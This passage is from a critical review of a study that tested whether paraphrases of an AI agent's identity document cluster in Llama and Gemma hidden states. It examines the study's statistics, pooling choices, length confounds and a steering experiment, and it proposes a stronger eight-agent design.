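| Gemma | 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 3.1 |
| Gemma | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 2.6 |
| Gemma | 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 2.8 |

At layers 8 and 24 of Llama, every distance among YAR documents is smaller than every distance to a control. Vasilenko fixed the three layers and published the plan before collecting data, so the result doesn't come from picking the best of 32 layers. The same pattern appears in a second model, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one network.

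### A map of 16 points

On the t-SNE maps, the YAR documents form one cluster, the controls lie elsewhere, and the five-sentence distillation is outside both groups. The appendix justifies the perplexity of 5 as within the recommended range of 5 to 50, but that range suits much larger datasets. Here each point has only 15 possible neighbours, so a perplexity of 5 covers a third of them.

Even so, a perplexity of 5 is reasonable, because each YAR document has seven others in its group and each control has six. The bigger weakness is that the paper shows only one map per layer, made with one seed and one perplexity, and no maps of noise for comparison. Vasilenko uses the maps only as illustrations and bases the conclusions on the distances.

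The maps also don't show how far away the distillation is. At layer 8, its cosine distance from the centroid of the YAR documents is 0.248, while the average distance between a YAR document and a control is 0.026. The distillation is a summary of YAR, yet it is almost ten times as far from YAR as a full document about another agent is, and at layer 24 it is still three times as far. These distances therefore can't mainly reflect identity.

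### Fifteen documents and 84 distances

The reported p-values run from about 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−37</sup>. They come from a t-test that treats the 84 distances as independent, although each YAR document contributes to 14 of them.

Vasilenko also ran a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles. None gave a larger difference than the real labels, and Vasilenko reports p < 0.0001. Vasilenko doesn't state whether the shuffles moved the labels of whole documents or of individual distances, but this p-value is too small for whole documents. There are only 6,435 ways to choose seven controls from 15 documents, so the lowest possible p is 1/6,435, about 0.00016. A later test uses three controls, which allows 165 labellings and a minimum p of 0.006, but Vasilenko again reports p < 0.0001.

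Both results would make sense if the test shuffled individual distances, or if it shuffled documents but counted only differences strictly larger than the real one, which leaves out shuffles that reproduce the real labels. The reported p-values are too low in either case.

A correct test would very probably still give a significant result. The YAR documents are so much closer to each other than to the controls that the real labelling almost certainly gives the largest difference of all 6,435 possible labellings, which would make the p-value 0.00016. But that would only confirm that eight versions of one text resemble each other, so the main comparison has a sample size of one for a claim about identity documents in general.

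### An effect size with a ceiling

The paper reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Vasilenko's project page gives 1.912 for layer 8 of Llama. The usual formula, which divides by the standard deviation within the two groups, gives about 4.4. The published value matches dividing by the standard deviation of all 84 distances together, which grows with the gap between the groups. With groups of 28 and 56, that version of d can't exceed about 2.1, however large the gap is.

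This affects one of the paper's conclusions. When Vasilenko cut every document to its first 512 tokens, d at layer 8 was 3.09, and the paper concludes that truncation amplifies the effect because the identity signal is concentrated early in the document. But 3.09 is above the ceiling, so it must come from a different formula. If that is the usual formula, d fell from 4.4 for full documents to 3.1 at 512 tokens and 2.4 at 256. The ratio of the two average distances also fell, from 2.5 to 1.8 to 1.4. Longer passages therefore separated YAR from the controls better.

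### Paraphrases of one text against different texts

The main comparison is between eight versions of one text and seven different texts. Versions of a recipe would probably cluster in the same way, so a researcher who wants to know whether identity documents are special has to compare paraphrases of an identity document with paraphrases of something else.

Vasilenko partly addressed this by writing seven paraphrases for one control agent, a financial analyst called Sigma. These also formed a tight group, and Vasilenko acknowledges that paraphrases cluster in general. He then claims, more narrowly, that YAR's versions cluster more tightly than Sigma's because YAR's document is richer. Distances among YAR's versions were 12–17% smaller than among Sigma's on Llama and 17–34% smaller on Gemma.

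Length is a simpler explanation. The paper gives the length of Sigma's document as 146 words, about a quarter of YAR's 609, and averaging over more tokens makes encodings more alike. The 146-word figure is also hard to reconcile with the statement that all controls were within 15% of YAR's token count. Either the paraphrased version of Sigma was shorter than the one in the main experiment, or one of the figures is wrong. Tightness also depends on how freely the writer rewrote each text, which can easily differ between documents.

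We can estimate the distances among the seven controls from the published figures. At layer 24 of Llama, the YAR and control centroids are 0.0105 apart. The average distance between the groups is roughly this gap plus the average distance of each group's members from their own centroid. That implies that two controls are typically about 0.020 apart, almost as far as a control is from YAR (0.022), as one would expect if YAR were simply one agent among eight.

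On Gemma, the same calculation gives a distance of about 0.0045 between two control agents and 0.0041 between two versions of Sigma. Different agents may therefore be nearly as similar in this model as paraphrases of one agent, although the difference in length makes the comparison uncertain.

### Structure, wording and names

The structural controls are among the best parts of the study. In one, Vasilenko replaced the controls' command blocks with YAR's, which brought the controls closer to YAR by only 0.0009 on Llama and 0.0004 on Gemma, a small fraction of the main gap.

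A stricter version used three new documents that had YAR's eleven section headings and command vocabulary and were almost exactly as long. Only the content differed, with an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach as the agents. These documents were still clearly further from YAR than its paraphrases were, so format can't explain the whole effect.

Format explains more of the gap between the two average distances than the paper suggests. Vasilenko puts the structural share on Llama at about 15%, but the gap shrank by a third at layer 16, from 0.0208 to 0.0137, and by a quarter at layer 24. On Gemma it shrank by 16% at layer 16 and by close to zero at layer 24. The paper treats the lack of significant differences as proof that format has no effect in Gemma's deeper layers, but three documents are too few to establish that.

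None of the four ablations tests whether wording explains the result. Paraphrases of YAR's document presumably repeat the agent's name, facts about its user and terms for its memory system, while the controls use other names and terms. Word counts might separate the groups just as well. To support its conclusion that the effect is semantic, the paper needs a word-count baseline, ideally with all the names replaced.

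### Why the last token showed nothing

With last-token pooling, the effect disappeared. At layer 8, the average distance was 0.234 among YAR documents and 0.238 between YAR documents and the controls. Vasilenko deserves credit for reporting this result and following it up.

The paper attributes this to the last token's state encoding what comes next, not the content of the document. That can't be true in general, since *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found last-token pooling best for detecting environmental content. The final token of a document may just be a poor one to measure. If one version ends with a bracket and another with a full stop, their last states will differ for that reason alone.

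Vasilenko repeated the test on documents cut to 512 and 256 tokens and again found no effect. But cutting a text at a fixed length usually ends it mid-sentence on an arbitrary word. Distances rose to about 0.75 both within and between groups, as expected when the final words are unrelated.

A better test would add the same user question to every document and record the hidden state at the question's last token, where the model is about to reply. This would also fit the paper's question better, because an identity document matters only if it affects the agent's replies. Until someone runs that test, the null result is weak evidence against the claim, but it leaves averages over long documents as the claim's only support.

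### The distillation and the first token

Vasilenko compared the distillation with 30 random excerpts from YAR's document, each about 88 words long. The distillation was closer to the YAR centroid than any of the excerpts were, in both models and at all three layers. At layer 8 of Llama, the distillation's distance was 0.248, while the excerpts averaged 0.583 and the closest was 0.522.

The paper also reports an earlier excerpt that had a distance of only 0.198 and beat the distillation. Vasilenko calls it unrepresentative. Its distance is 11 standard deviations below the average of the later 30 excerpts, so it is very unlikely to be a chance result of the same procedure. Something else probably differed, such as how the excerpt was cut or how many tokens it had.

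Token count matters because the first token's hidden state is very large and nearly the same for every text, so it has more weight in an average over fewer tokens. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found this large first-token state at layer 24 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found similarly extreme values in Gemma 2 9B. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) excluded the first token because including it gave almost any two words a cosine similarity near 1. Vasilenko's formula averages over every token, including the first.

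Suppose the first state is 300 times as long as the average of the others and at right angles to it, and that this average is the same for every text. At the full document's rate of 2.7 tokens per word, 88 words make about 236 tokens. A text with that many tokens would be 0.25 from the full document purely because it is shorter, and a text of 80 tokens would be 0.57 away. These distances resemble the real ones, but the ratio of 300 is invented, so the resemblance is not evidence that text length caused the real distances. The example does show that matching excerpts by word count isn't enough if they split into different numbers of tokens.

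The same calculation suggests that the main result is fairly safe from this problem. The length limits allow texts of 1,386 to 1,875 tokens, and texts at those two extremes would be only about 0.0015 apart, a tenth of the gap between groups at layer 8.

Even with equal token counts, a summary covers the whole document while an excerpt covers one part, so the summary should be closer to the average for almost any kind of text. The missing comparison is with distillations of the other agents. If a five-sentence summary of the fitness coach were equally close to the YAR centroid, the result would have nothing to do with YAR.

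A related experiment has the same problem with short texts. Vasilenko gave Llama the preprint about YAR without the identity document, and reports that this covered 65% of the distance between a neutral prompt and the full document at layer 24. An unrelated preprint about protein folding covered 55%. Most of the apparent movement towards YAR therefore came from reading a long text of any kind. The remaining difference could reflect the subject of AI agents, so a description of another agent would have been a better control.

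### Geometry, dynamics and steering

The paper distinguishes two claims. The geometric claim is that documents with the same meaning occupy a tighter region. The dynamical claim, proposed by Chytas and Singh, is that the layers pull hidden states towards a fixed point. Vasilenko makes only the geometric claim and leaves the dynamical one open. This is the right reading of the data, though the title and phrases such as "reaches the attractor" suggest a stronger claim.

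The paper treats shrinking distances among YAR documents as consistent with progressive convergence, and counts this as support in both models. But the distances to the controls also shrank between layers 8 and 24. The ratio of control distances to distances among YAR documents rose from 2.5 to 3.2 in Llama and fell from 3.1 to 2.8 in Gemma. Relative to the controls, the YAR documents became tighter in Llama and slightly looser in Gemma, so the trend that should indicate convergence did not replicate.

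An exploratory steering experiment comes closer to testing whether the model uses this direction. Vasilenko added the difference between the YAR and control centroids, scaled to various strengths, at layer 24 of Llama. Replies to five questions were scored for behaviour typical of YAR, such as referring to past conversations. The average score rose from a baseline of 1.40 out of 5 to 1.80 at the lowest strength, and fell below the baseline at the two highest.

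That gain is two points in total across the five replies. Loading the full identity document added only three points, so even the document barely changed the scores. The test included no random vector for comparison, and the reported gain is the best of four strengths. Vasilenko fairly describes the result as directional. On Gemma the test failed because the model's prompt format has no place for a system prompt, and the paper reports the failure openly.

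### A study with eight agents

A stronger study would use one document for each of eight agents, including YAR, and eight documents that don't describe agents, such as equipment manuals. Eight writers would each write one version of all 16 documents in their own layout, so that layout and freedom of paraphrase don't vary with the agent. Vasilenko's main run took 87 seconds, so writing the 128 texts would take most of the time.

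*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) has already combined personas with paraphrases. It found that rewording the persona prompts hardly changed the average distances between personas, in both a small and a large Qwen model.

All the texts should have nearly the same number of tokens, and the encodings should leave out the first token. The analysis should be repeated with word counts, with an untrained model, and with every name replaced by a neutral label. Each agent also needs a distillation that matches the others in token count.

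The 64 agent documents give 224 pairs with the same agent and different writers, and 224 with different agents and the same writer. To test whether the agent matters, the researcher would shuffle the agent labels within each writer's eight documents. To test whether identity documents are special, the researcher would calculate one tightness score for each of the 16 subjects and compare the eight agents with the eight manuals. There are 12,870 ways to split 16 scores into two groups of eight, so this test can give strong evidence.

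| Outcome | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| Versions of one agent are closer than versions of different agents, but word counts show the same pattern | Paraphrases share words, and the encodings may add nothing |
| The pattern remains with names replaced and is clearly stronger than in word counts and the untrained model | The trained model's encodings carry the content of the documents |
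| Agents and manuals cluster about equally tightly, with a narrow confidence interval | Paraphrases cluster in general, and identity documents are not special |
| Agents cluster more tightly than manuals | Identity documents differ from manuals in a way that needs explaining |
| Each distillation is closest to its own agent's centroid | Short summaries preserve information that distinguishes the agents |
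| Each agent's vector produces that agent's behaviour more than other agents' vectors and random vectors do | Altering these directions can change behaviour in a way specific to the agent |
| Small changes to a hidden state shrink over the layers, relative to the distances between agents | The layers pull nearby states together, as the dynamical claim requires |

If YAR turned out to be the tightest of the eight agents, that alone would be weak evidence that it is unusual, since any agent has a one-in-eight chance of coming first. A ranking like this would need at least 20 agents to reach significance at the usual 5% level.
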